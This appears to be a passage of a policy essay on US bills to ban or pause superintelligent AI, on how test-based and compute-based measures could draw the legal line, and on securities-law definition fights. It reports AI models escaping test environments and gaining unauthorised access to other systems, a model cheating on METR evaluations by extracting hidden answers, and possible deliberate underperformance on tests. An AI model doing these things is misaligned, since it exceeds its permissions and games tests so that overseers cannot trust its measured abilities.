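The bill's other permanent prohibition, which has received less attention, bans systems that display "superintelligence precursor characteristics", Casar told reporters. Roll Call's examples are the ability to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. HK01 also lists evading shutdown commands, carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks and recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself. Casar described recursive self-improvement as a target of the bill, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

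Accounts differ on what happens to a system with one of these characteristics. HK01 and Roll Call describe a ban. In Stan's account of the official section-by-section summary, a system's ability to change its own functions is a warning sign to watch for. Under the September summary, the agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the department could order companies to disconnect a system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperative. These accounts may all be correct, since a department could watch for an ability, order its removal and forbid sale in the meantime. Companies would still much prefer a rule that let them remove the feature and keep selling the product.

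The list is also very broad if a capacity alone is enough to bring a product under the ban. A poker program deceives humans whenever it bluffs, and almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie on request. A coding assistant that edits its own settings file has modified its own functions, though few people would call that a step towards superintelligence. The final wording may contain limits that exclude such cases.

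Some of the characteristics describe models that already exist. MeriTalk reports that OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems, and that a Meta model hacked another company. Sanders's office cited such incidents as a reason for the bill, so the sponsors may well intend it to cover these models. But if an incident is used to prove that a model has a banned characteristic, companies that disclose incidents will be easier to prosecute than those that don't.

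### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

A year earlier, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had introduced a different bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), or S. 2938. It would require the developer of any system trained on more than 10^26 operations to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and, on request, to hand over its code, training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). The bill contains no permanent ban, but a developer that refused could not deploy the system and would owe at least $1 million a day. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

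The bill also defines superintelligence, with three characteristics that a system must have together:

- It can enable a device or software to work autonomously and effectively for long stretches, in open-ended environments and with broad objectives.
- It can enable a device or software to match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
- It can potentially give a device or software the capacity to modify its own functions in ways that could plausibly circumvent human control.

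Because of the phrase "can enable", the definition could cover a model that does nothing on its own but would run for days if someone connected it to the right software. It also covers AI that someone could easily modify to have all three characteristics.

Under the 2025 definition in S. 2938, self-modification is one of three conditions, and it counts only if it threatens human control. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, as Roll Call describes it, a system's ability to modify its own functions is enough for a ban. A chatbot as knowledgeable as any professional, but unable to act or change itself, would fall outside the S. 2938 definition. On ability alone, though, S. 2938 is broader than the Sanders–Casar bill because it includes AI that only matches people.

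For now, the Department of Energy would use this definition to advise Congress on whether superintelligence was likely and how to respond, with nationalisation among the options. Meeting it would not make a product illegal. Companies would have more reason to fight over the 10^26 threshold, which the bill makes hard to change. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of an advanced system, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution that became law. A threshold that suited one company could therefore remain in force long after it stopped making sense.

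However, definitions from one bill do reappear in others. The September 2026 summary used the phrases "match or exceed human cognitive performance" and "can easily be modified to exhibit", which also appear in S. 2938. When the sponsors replaced "a broad range" with "most", they matched the breadth of Hawley and Blumenthal's definition. Anyone who influences a definition in a modest bill may later see it used in a much harsher one.

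Aguirre's tiers, like the definition in S. 2938, depend on a combination of properties. A developer near one of his lines risks a heavier duty, while one near the Sanders–Casar line risks dissolution. The exact wording therefore matters less in Aguirre's proposal, except in his cap on computing power.

### Five invented products

The invented cases below show how much the draft bans' wordings differ. In them, a regulator divides intellectual work into 100 fields and compares each product with the people who work in each field. None of the products could overthrow a government.

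The office assistant runs on a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations. It beats professionals in 40 fields and matches them in another 20. It asks its user to approve each step.

The unattended agent is the same model without the approval step. It works for days by itself and writes new tools when it needs them. Nobody can easily tell from outside what it has changed.

The drug-design model took 2 × 10^25 operations to train. It beats chemists at designing molecules and can do nothing else.

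The router is a small program that sends each question to one of 60 narrow tools, all of which outperform professionals in their fields. Training took 4 × 10^23 operations per tool, or 2.4 × 10^25 in total. The system only answers questions, and making it act independently would require a new design.

The publisher of the open-weight model lets anyone download and alter it. The model took 8 × 10^24 operations to train and matches professionals in 30 fields. With a weekend of cheap retraining, a user can make it perform like the unattended agent.

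The table shows whether each wording would apply. The entries for the Sanders–Casar bill follow the published accounts of it.

| Product | Summary of 3 September | Bill as introduced: superintelligence | Bill as introduced: precursor list | Bill as introduced: 10^25 pause | S. 2938: superintelligence | Aguirre's scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office assistant | Yes | No | Unclear | Yes | Yes, if the approval step is easy to remove | Top tier, if the approval step is easy to remove |
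| Unattended agent | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Top tier |
| Drug-design model | No | No | Probably | Yes | No | Safety review |
| Router with 60 tools | Yes | Yes | No | Only if the tools' compute is added together | No | Audits and registration |
| Open-weight model | Yes | No | After retraining | No | Yes, because users can easily change it | Top tier after retraining |

The new definition of superintelligence catches only the router. This is odd, because the router is probably the easiest of the five to supervise. The agent is not caught because it beats professionals in 40 fields and "most" would require 51, so an update that added 11 fields would make it illegal. The definition does not depend on how independently the agent works.

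The result also depends on how the regulator divides up the fields. Suppose that 25 of the 60 fields in which the agent does not beat professionals are branches of law. If the regulator treated law as a single field, there would be 76 fields, and the agent would lead in 40 of them, or 53 per cent. It would then count as superintelligence, although the product had not changed. This example assumes that tests can reliably measure whether the agent beats professionals in a field.

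The pause covers the assistant, the agent and the drug-design model, whose dangers have little in common. It does not cover the open-weight model, even after a user has turned it into the equivalent of the agent. S. 2938 has a similar gap. It would classify both the agent and the open-weight model as superintelligence, but their developers would not have to join the testing programme because neither model reaches 10^26 operations.

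### The words that companies would want to change

The office assistant's seller would have welcomed the removal of the word "match", which made its product legal under the superintelligence clause. It would also want an exemption for products that ask for human approval before each action. The agent's seller could not use that exemption without giving up the feature its customers pay for. A company that sold only the assistant could present the request as a safety measure and gain a market from it. Whether the exemption reduced any danger would depend largely on how hard the approval step was to remove.

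The agent's seller would concentrate on the precursor list. It could ask Congress to borrow the qualification from S. 2938, so that an agent modifying its own functions would count as a precursor only where this could plausibly circumvent human control. This is reasonable because the unqualified version covers trivial changes. But the test would then be whether the change is dangerous, which lawyers can dispute for years, instead of whether the agent changes itself, which an engineer can check.

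The drug-design company would want the term "general-purpose" in the definition of advanced AI, because it would exempt the company's model from the pause. There is a decent safety case for this wording, since a program that knows only chemistry is unlikely to escape human control. The program could still help someone design a poison, so the weapons clause would have to remain. An exemption for "medical research" would be worse because it would depend on the seller's declared purpose, and the pipe tobacco makers showed how little such a declaration can mean.

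The router's legal status depends on whether the law applies the 10^25 threshold to each model or to the whole system. Each tool is at one twenty-fifth of the threshold, but together the tools are well over it. The seller would want the law to refer to "a single model", and a competitor with one large model would want it to add up all the components. S. 2938 does not settle this, because it defines an AI system as a particular "model, program, or tool", and the router is a program made of models.

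A company that sells access to its AI over the internet without releasing the weights has a strong interest in the phrase "can easily be modified", because it can control changes to its product and a publisher of open-weight models can't. If the phrase returned to the bill, the publisher would be responsible for any changes its users might make in a weekend, so it would want a limit on "easily", such as a maximum cost of retraining. Tom's Guide reports that the ban covers acquiring superintelligence, and HK01 reports that it covers owning or funding it. Somebody who downloaded a model and retrained it past the line at home could also be breaking the law.

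S. 2938 deals with users more explicitly. Anyone who "substantially modifies" an advanced system for use in commerce counts as its developer, and releasing an open-source system counts as deploying it. A small firm that adapted a very large open model could therefore have the same duties as the laboratory that built it.

All five companies would care about the word "human", and each would prefer the bar to be set at the level of the best expert in a field. That change would give a company an advantage over the others only if its product were the only one near the bar.

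### The dispute over breadth

The sponsors present the bill as a ban on a narrow class of AI and a temporary stop for a wider one. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he hopes for medical breakthroughs. Sanders has acknowledged AI's value in science and healthcare. The bill's wording only partly supports them, because a compute threshold excludes most AI products but does not distinguish medical models from others. A large enough drug-design model would therefore be stopped too. The Standard writes that the bill "generally" defines advanced AI by compute, so there may be exceptions.

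Some employees of the affected companies support the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who said he was not speaking for his employer. Their support is good evidence of sincere fear inside the industry, but little evidence of what definition their employers would accept.

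Of the critics, the Alliance for Secure AI is closest to the sponsors' aims. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, credited Sanders and Casar with taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". He did not say which clause he would narrow. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* objects to the definition, arguing that computers have exceeded people at specialised tasks for decades and that regulators would have to decide at what point improvement across many tasks becomes unacceptable. The five products support this objection, since moving a few fields from one side to the other reverses the result.

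Other opponents object to the pause more than to the definition of superintelligence. Casar said some people, including some in the tech industry, resist a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The Standard reports a related fear that slower development would weaken American competitiveness. A better definition would not satisfy these critics, because the pause does not depend on the definition.

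Companies have also proposed their own limits. According to TechRadar, OpenAI has suggested raising the permitted level of intelligence gradually as safety techniques improve, whereas Sanders wants a permanent prohibition. OpenAI's approach would require redrawing the line repeatedly. The companies with the most advanced models would have the best information about where to put it and the most to gain from each move.

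President Trump opposes such a ban. He told the UN General Assembly that the United States would "only encourage superintelligence". Common Dreams reports that he has also ordered his administration to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government documents because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake. If officials follow the order, federal documents will use nearly the same term for a spam filter and for the technology the bill would ban. A statutory definition would still determine what the law covers, but the public debate about what Congress is banning would become harder to follow.

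### Where the bills stand

In September, when Republicans controlled Congress, the Los Angeles Times considered the Sanders–Casar bill unlikely to pass. In November the Democrats won majorities of at least 259–173 in the House and 56–44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the original House sponsors, then called for the pause and the ban to lead the party's agenda from the first day.

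The new majorities are not large enough to pass the bill against united opposition. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. Trump could veto the bill if it passed, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override him, or 290 votes in the House if every member voted. The Standard notes that his Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models, which is roughly what the charter system would require.

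Perrigo reported a parallel British bill against superintelligent AI, but it is unlikely to pass because the government has rejected a ban.

The Sanders–Casar bills remain in committee. The Senate version went to the Committee on Commerce, Science and Transportation, as S. 2938 had a year earlier. All of these bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. TechRadar reports that Sanders intends to revive his bill when the new Congress convenes. The sponsors will have to file a new text and can change the wording when they do.

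It is unclear which members of Congress would then edit the definitions. The House version went to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, declined in October to rule out a special panel on AI. But Lau and colleagues relay a report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI, lost the contest for Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer on 1 December. Schumer has not taken a position on a joint committee.

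## Whether tests can fix the line between tool and general AI

The five invented products were easy to sort because the regulator in the example could reliably measure whether each one beat professionals in a field. Examiners enforcing a real ban would have to decide whether a company may stay in business using a few existing measurements that researchers built to track AI progress.

### Task length as a measure of autonomy

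The best-known measure of how much an AI can do on its own comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure, the 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and each attempt is marked as a success or a failure. METR fits a curve to the results to show how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and the time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent.

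The curve is ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*, where *p* is the chance of success, *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) is the odds of success and *t* is the time the task takes a human. α is higher for more capable agents, and β is higher when the odds of success fall faster as tasks get longer. Suppose each doubling of a task's length halves an agent's odds, and the agent has even odds on 16-hour tasks. Its odds on 4-hour tasks are then 4 to 1, or an 80 per cent chance of success. Its horizon is 16 hours at 50 per cent reliability, 4 hours at 80 per cent and just under 2 hours at 90 per cent. A law against agents with a horizon above 8 hours would ban this agent if it measured the horizon at 50 per cent reliability, but permit it at 80 or 90 per cent.

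In June 2026, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

METR (2026) calculated three horizons for Sol. If cheating counts as failure, which is METR's usual rule, the horizon is 11.3 hours. If METR discards the attempts in which Sol cheated, the horizon is 71 hours. If cheating counts as success, it is more than 270 hours, far beyond what the tasks can measure reliably. METR considers none of the three robust. Even under the usual rule, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 5 to 40 hours.

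Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, a model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, under the usual rule, which counts cheating as failure. A legal limit of 24 hours would permit both models under that rule, but it could ban Sol alone if cheating counted as success. The usual rule is reasonable because a customer who wants a working program gets nothing from a faked result, but there is also a reasonable argument for counting cheating as success, since breaking out of a test is the sort of ability that worries people who want a ban. Under the usual rule, the more a model cheats, the shorter its measured horizon and the more easily it passes as a tool, which is a perverse effect for a law to have.

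The seller also had some control over what METR could publish. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post because METR had received confidential information. METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public facts.

### How long people take

A time horizon also depends on the people METR times. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that METR had no valid human times for 29 per cent of the 228 tasks behind its results for most of 2026, and used an expert's estimate instead. Human times are missing more often for long tasks, which matter most for the strongest models. In January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

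ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous writer, reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) and calculated that a systematic error in the human times as large as the normal spread between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Sol's horizon of 11.3 hours would become about 5 hours or about 26. METR leaves out people who fail a task, and taking them into account would raise horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. The time horizons take to double was much steadier, changing by less than 10 per cent in every variation. That is reassuring for forecasters, but a legal limit depends on the length of the horizon.

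### Which tasks count

On 20 November, METR released *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update includes longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

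OpenAI gets much lower results when it measures its agents on its own research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October they succeeded on 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. Results varied widely by type of work, with agents succeeding 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs and 25 per cent of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. Under a law that limited horizons to eight hours, a company could cite its internal figures to claim it was well within the limit, while METR's tasks put its best model far over.

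Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks overstate what AI can do because their designers choose tidy tasks that a computer can mark. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean an AI can replace someone for a day. Tidy tasks and paid work are both valid tests, but they measure different abilities, and a legislator would have to choose one.

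### Autonomy as a design choice

METR states that a time horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, and that the agent usually works several times faster than a person. A time horizon does not directly measure autonomy, and a model with a long one could still be sold in a product that stops for permission at every step.

In *Position*, a paper written in 2023 and revised in 2025, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind treat autonomy separately from ability. They propose six levels of autonomy, inspired partly by the levels of driving automation. At level 0 a person does everything. AI is a tool at level 1, a consultant that acts only when asked at level 2, a collaborator at level 3, an expert that leads the work at level 4 and a fully autonomous agent at level 5. They argue that greater ability "unlocks" higher levels but does not determine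 which one a product uses. Designers and users choose the level, and they may sensibly choose a low one for a very capable model.

If that is right, examining a model alone cannot settle whether it is a tool. The hypothetical office assistant and unattended agent, for example, run on the same model. Examiners would have to test each product's autonomy level and how easily a customer could raise it. Because the scale defines its levels by description and example, they would also have to judge whether a coding assistant that proposes its own next steps is a consultant or a collaborator.

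### Testing generality with unfamiliar games

The same DeepMind paper graded AI against people who have the relevant skill. "Competent" AI does at least as well as the median person, "expert" AI reaches the 90th percentile, "exceptional" AI the 99th, and "superhuman" AI beats everyone. To earn a grade as general AI, a system must reach that level on most cognitive tasks, but Morris and colleagues did not list the tasks or set the share it must pass. They wrote that examiners can show that a system falls short of a level by finding tasks that people can typically do and it cannot. That would help a company argue that its product is not general AI, since any long enough list of human tasks includes some that the product fails.

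ARC-AGI-3 tests one important part of generality, the ability to learn something new. It consists of simple computer games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many moves the player needs compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent for the same model in two different harnesses, the software around a model.

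ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, uses the same standard harness for every company's models. In it, a model's earlier thinking carries over only through the notes it writes. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve the model's private reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. The choice of harness affected the score more than the amount of reasoning did. With reasoning switched off, Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the adapter, far above its best result in the standard harness.

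Both harnesses are defensible. ARC Prize wants a like-for-like comparison and believes that a future AGI should succeed with the plain harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued in July that the plain harness makes a model forget its own plans, unlike customers' products. On the public games, the two settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

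Sources disagree about how open the adapter is. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* calls it proprietary and inaccessible to rival developers, while The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that it uses documented features that any developer can call. Both may be partly right, since those features run only OpenAI's models. Rivals can have their own harnesses, and The Next Web reports that one built by Nvidia took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2 per cent to clearing every level. The more serious problem for a regulator is that ARC Prize cannot see the reasoning that the adapter preserves, so an official test using the adapter would depend on software that the examiner could not fully inspect.

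The human baseline for this test is uncertain too. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of moves among those who completed it, which leaves out people who gave up. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48 per cent on the public games, although it has an interest in a low figure. Astra's 62.7 per cent is higher than that estimate for the average person but well below the official baseline. The comparison with OpenAI's estimate is only rough because Astra's score comes from a different set of games.

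OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model "saturates" the test at 99.9 per cent. ARC Prize accepts the result but does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and closed goals and do not represent the real world's complexity. Newsroom America reports that on METR's more open-ended tasks, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful. If a company were accused of selling general AI, it could cite that failure in its defence, and its accuser could cite the 99.9 per cent score.

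Scores can also change after publication. According to The Next Web, Fortune found that OpenAI had altered five figures in its launch post, changing one from 4.2 per cent to 2 per cent and back. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points. A difference that small could decide whether selling a product near a legal cut-off is a crime.

Better statistics would not settle the disagreement about which abilities matter. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that every definition of AGI contains a judgement about what is valuable. OpenAI's definition counts economically valuable work, and the DeepMind levels leave out physical tasks. If cooking and nursing counted, a chatbot would fail at a large share of human work and might never qualify as general.

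### How to count training compute

Compute looks more solid because the developer only has to count operations. The first of two common methods estimates the total from the model's size and the amount of text it reads. Training a standard language model takes about six operations per parameter (one of the numbers it learns) for each token (a fragment of text) it reads. A model with 100 billion parameters that reads 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the 10^25 threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill.

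The second method starts from the hardware. At full speed, 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, could perform 2.6 × 10^25 operations in 30 days. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so the developer multiplies that total by the share of full speed they actually reached. At 38 per cent, the total is 9.8 × 10^24 and the model is legal, but at 40 per cent it is 1.04 × 10^25 and the model is illegal. A company that kept its own logs would have some room to choose which share to report.

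A larger question is which operations count toward the total. After the model in the first example has been trained on its text, the developer might improve it through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training rewards success. If that takes another 1.5 × 10^24 operations, the total rises to 1.05 × 10^25, which is over the line. The developer may also have made failed trial runs or used a larger model to write the training text. Aguirre's plan would count the operations used to train that larger model.

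Compute spent when customers use a model is harder to deal with. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the foundation's competition, identifies the main theme of 2025 as the "refinement loop", in which a program attempts a task, receives feedback, improves its answer and tries again. The extra work adds nothing to the training total. Some of these methods got competitive scores with networks of only 7 million parameters and no general training beforehand. These scores were on one narrow kind of puzzle, so they do not show that a tiny network could do general work.

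Astra's results show the same weakness. Its training compute was the same in every run, but in the standard harness it scored 17.5 per cent on low reasoning effort and 62.7 per cent on maximum. More reasoning did not always help, since Astra scored 35.2 per cent with none. A law could also count the operations performed when a model is used, but the rule would then lose the main advantage of a bright line, because a developer cannot know before release how many operations its customers will run.

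### Who gains from each setting

The table lists choices that someone must make before a test or a count could decide whether a product is legal. A stricter choice bans more products. The entries on who gains are inferences from how the measurements work and do not record what any company has asked for.

| Setting | Strict choice | Likely to gain | Loose choice | Likely to gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
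| Harness | The best one anybody has built for the model | Makers of narrow tools, which no harness makes general | The same plain one for every model | A firm whose product depends on its own elaborate harness |
| Pass mark | Success half the time | A firm whose product is dependable on short tasks and hopeless on long ones | Success nearly every time | A firm whose product sometimes finishes very long tasks but often fails |
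| Task set | Coding and mathematics, which a computer can mark | Sellers of products for writing or conversation | A wide set that includes judgement and physical work | Sellers of coding agents |
| Human baseline | Ordinary adults, including those who fail | A small firm whose product most people still beat | Leading experts | The firm with the most advanced model |
| Operations counted | All training, including that of larger models used as teachers | Firms that train every model from scratch | The final model's own training only | Firms that make small models from large ones |

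Companies currently want high scores because they help sell products, but a ban on general AI would make them want low ones. In July, OpenAI argued for the harness that tripled its model's score. If a high score meant dissolution, OpenAI would have reason to recommend the plain harness instead, and ARC Prize's argument for a neutral comparison would then support its case.

A regulator would also need the company's help to find out what a model can do. For the Sol test, OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up its own harness, and METR normally adjusts the software around a model on practice tasks before the results count. Under a ban, a company would have a strong incentive to provide a poor guide, or to train its model to do badly on the tasks it expected to be tested on.

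### The case for a rough measure

Some inaccuracy may be acceptable in a measure that companies cannot keep disputing. Sol's horizon grew more than twentyfold with one change to the scoring rule, and examiners would face a similar dispute over scoring whenever a model found a new way to cheat. In the compute examples, the disputed choices changed the total by less than a fifth. Teacher models can change it much more, but legislators can publicly settle whether to count them, with a single sentence, before anyone knows which company the answer will hurt most. This is Kaplow's argument for rules, and it is strongest where regulators depend on those they regulate for information.

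A fixed measure has the same weakness as the tobacco tax. The law would be hard to dispute, but AI developers could easily satisfy it without making anything safer, by training with slightly fewer operations and using more computation when the model runs.

Legislators can combine compute thresholds with tests. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill uses compute only to decide which developers must submit to testing, so an error in the compute count would delay a harmless product and add paperwork, but would not by itself get it banned. Developers could still avoid the tests by staying below the threshold, and companies above it would have reason to dispute the test settings.

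Any measure works better if few products are close to the line. Nguyen and Fithian put GPT-4's horizon at about 4 minutes, and the lowest of Sol's three estimates is 11.3 hours. The errors described above are too small to confuse the two, so a one-hour limit would separate them under any of the scoring rules. But the gap between them would fill as products improved. METR's 2025 paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, a product at a quarter of the legal limit would reach it in fourteen months, and its seller would have a reason to dispute the settings.

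## How firms fought over the definition of a security

American sellers of investments have disputed since the 1940s whether their products are securities, a category that includes shares, bonds and much else. A company that offers a security to the public normally has to register it with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises investment markets, and give buyers a prospectus that explains the costs and risks. Only a registered broker-dealer, or someone who works under one, may sell it, and the seller may recommend it only to customers it suits. These rules don't apply to a product that is not a security, though another regulator may impose its own.

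### What counts as an investment contract

The Securities Act of 1933 lists familiar instruments and some vaguer terms, including "investment contract", which Congress did not define. The usual test for one comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities & Exchange Commission v. W. J. Howey Co* (1946). The Howey Company planted about 500 acres of citrus trees a year in Florida and offered half of them to the public in narrow strips, with a single row of 48 trees to the acre. Most buyers signed a contract, usually for ten years, that gave a sister company full possession of the land. The sister company tended the trees, pooled and sold the fruit, and paid each owner a share of the profit.

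The SEC sued because Howey had not registered the offer. Two lower courts saw ordinary land sales with a separate service agreement. The Supreme Court disagreed and found an investment contract, which has four parts:

- Somebody invests money. Howey's customers paid for their strips.
- The money goes into a common enterprise. Most strips were too small to farm economically alone, and the companies pooled the fruit.
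- The investor is led to expect profits. Howey's customers heard that the 1943–44 season had returned 20 per cent.
- The profits come solely from the efforts of the promoter or a third party. Most customers lived outside Florida and knew nothing about citrus, and they could not enter the land to market the crop without the company's consent.

The Court judged the deal by what customers were buying rather than by its paperwork. It called its definition "a flexible rather than a static principle", which makes it a standard in Kaplow's sense. An honest mistake about the law did not excuse Howey. It also did not matter that nine of 51 buyers had declined the service contract, because merely offering an unregistered security was illegal. Justice Frankfurter dissented. He thought the lower courts had good grounds to treat the land and the service as separate, and he saw no sign that Congress meant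 the law to cover innocent deals just because dishonest ones could look similar.

If profits had to come "solely" from the efforts of others, a promoter could escape securities law by giving each investor some trivial job. In a later case, the government lawyers Lee, Gonson and colleagues referred in *Brief for the Respondent in Opposition* to profits from the "entrepreneurial and managerial efforts of others", without the word "solely". They argued that the investors' legal rights to control the business were insubstantial and illusory. A regulator would similarly have to judge whether a user controls an AI agent when they approve every step without reading it.

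### Annuities that follow the stock market

An annuity is a contract in which an insurer takes a customer's savings and later pays them back, often as a regular income. The 1933 act exempts annuities issued by companies that state officials supervise. With a traditional fixed annuity, the insurer promises definite amounts and bears the investment risk. With a variable annuity, the customer's return rises and falls with a pool of investments. The Supreme Court held in 1959 that variable annuities were securities. In 1967 it reached the same conclusion about a contract that guaranteed half of the customer's payments, and all of them after ten years.

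Indexed annuities, which insurers introduced in the mid-1990s, fall between the two. The insurer pays a return that depends on a share index and guarantees a minimum. If the index rises 6 per cent, a contract with a 5 per cent cap pays 5 per cent, and one that passes on three quarters of the gain pays 4.5 per cent. The customer loses nothing in a year when the index falls, but may pay a charge of up to 15 or 20 per cent for withdrawing the money early. Insurers sold nearly all of these contracts without registering them, and annual sales grew from $4 billion in 1998 to $27.2 billion in 2005.

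The SEC moved the line in *Indexed Annuities And Certain Other Insurance Contracts* (2009), which adopted Rule 151A. A contract would lose the exemption if the insurer was more likely than not to pay out more than the guaranteed amount. For example, a contract would be a security if the index-linked return exceeded the guarantee in 60 of the 100 possible futures the insurer modeled, but the insurer could make it insurance by raising the guarantee until that happened in only 45. Unlike the heavier cigars, this redesign would give customers more of the safety that the exemption assumes. The SEC's economists expected typical contracts to count as securities.

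The legal argument was largely about the word "risk". The sellers said that risk meant losing the money paid in, and that their guarantees protected buyers against it. The SEC said that risk also meant not knowing what the return would be. It argued that the sellers' definition would make a broad portfolio of New York shares nearly riskless, since in the SEC's simulation such a portfolio had about a 6 per cent chance of losing money over ten years and 1 per cent over twenty. Both meanings are in common use, and the choice between them would determine how companies could sell about $25 billion of annuities a year.

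### The sellers on each side

Companies that depended on indexed annuities opposed the rule. These annuities made up about 97 per cent of American Equity's purchase payments in 2007, more than 85 per cent of annuity production at Aviva's American group and about two thirds of Allianz Life's premiums. Many independent agents also objected, because they could not sell a security unless they joined or worked with a broker-dealer. According to an industry estimate, they would have to share about $200 million in commissions.

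*Indexed Annuities and Certain Other Insurance Contracts* (Ambler, 2008) is a letter to the SEC on behalf of five large insurers that wanted indexed annuities to be registered: AXA Equitable, Hartford, MassMutual, MetLife and New York Life. At least two of them, AXA and Hartford, sold variable annuities, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *88% Of Public Comments Against Proposed Rule 151A*. Variable annuities already carried the costs that Rule 151A would impose on indexed annuities. The trade association for mutual funds, which are also securities, supported the rule as well.

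The SEC estimated that registration would cost the industry $82.5 million a year, or about a third of one per cent of 2007 sales. Some insurers would also have had to make a one-time payment of several million dollars for new accounts. The sellers' side forecast a much larger loss, with annual sales falling from $30 billion to $10 billion. The SEC complained that nobody had explained this forecast. It added that customers would still need financial products, so other insurers or issuers of securities might gain the revenue that indexed sellers lost. The indexed insurers were probably more worried about losing agents than about the paperwork.

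The five insurers' support for the rule is documented, but their motive can only be inferred. They may have wanted to raise rivals' costs, but it is equally plausible that they wanted competing products to face the same rules. These motives are hard to distinguish when a rival's product resembles one's own. However, in its own letter, Hartford joined the sellers in objecting that the SEC's test ignored how companies marketed the product.

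### How the indexed sellers won

American Equity and six other petitioners sued. In July 2009 a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington found that the SEC's reading of an ambiguous exemption was reasonable, according to Hamilton (2010), a securities law blogger. But it also held that the SEC's analysis of the rule's effect on efficiency, competition and capital formation was arbitrary. The sellers' coalition had told the SEC that the agency could not claim any efficiency gain without studying existing state rules, and the SEC had replied that it did not need to study them.

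The panel at first returned the rule to the SEC for more work. After Old Mutual, one of the insurers, asked for a rehearing, the court cancelled the rule on 12 July 2010, although the sellers had not persuaded the judges that its definition was wrong. In the D.C. Circuit's *American Equity Investment Life Insurance Company v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2010), the judges reasoned that the SEC was still analysing each state's law and could not know whether the analysis would support the rule. They also reasoned that cancelling the rule would disrupt little, because it had not taken effect and state regulation would continue.

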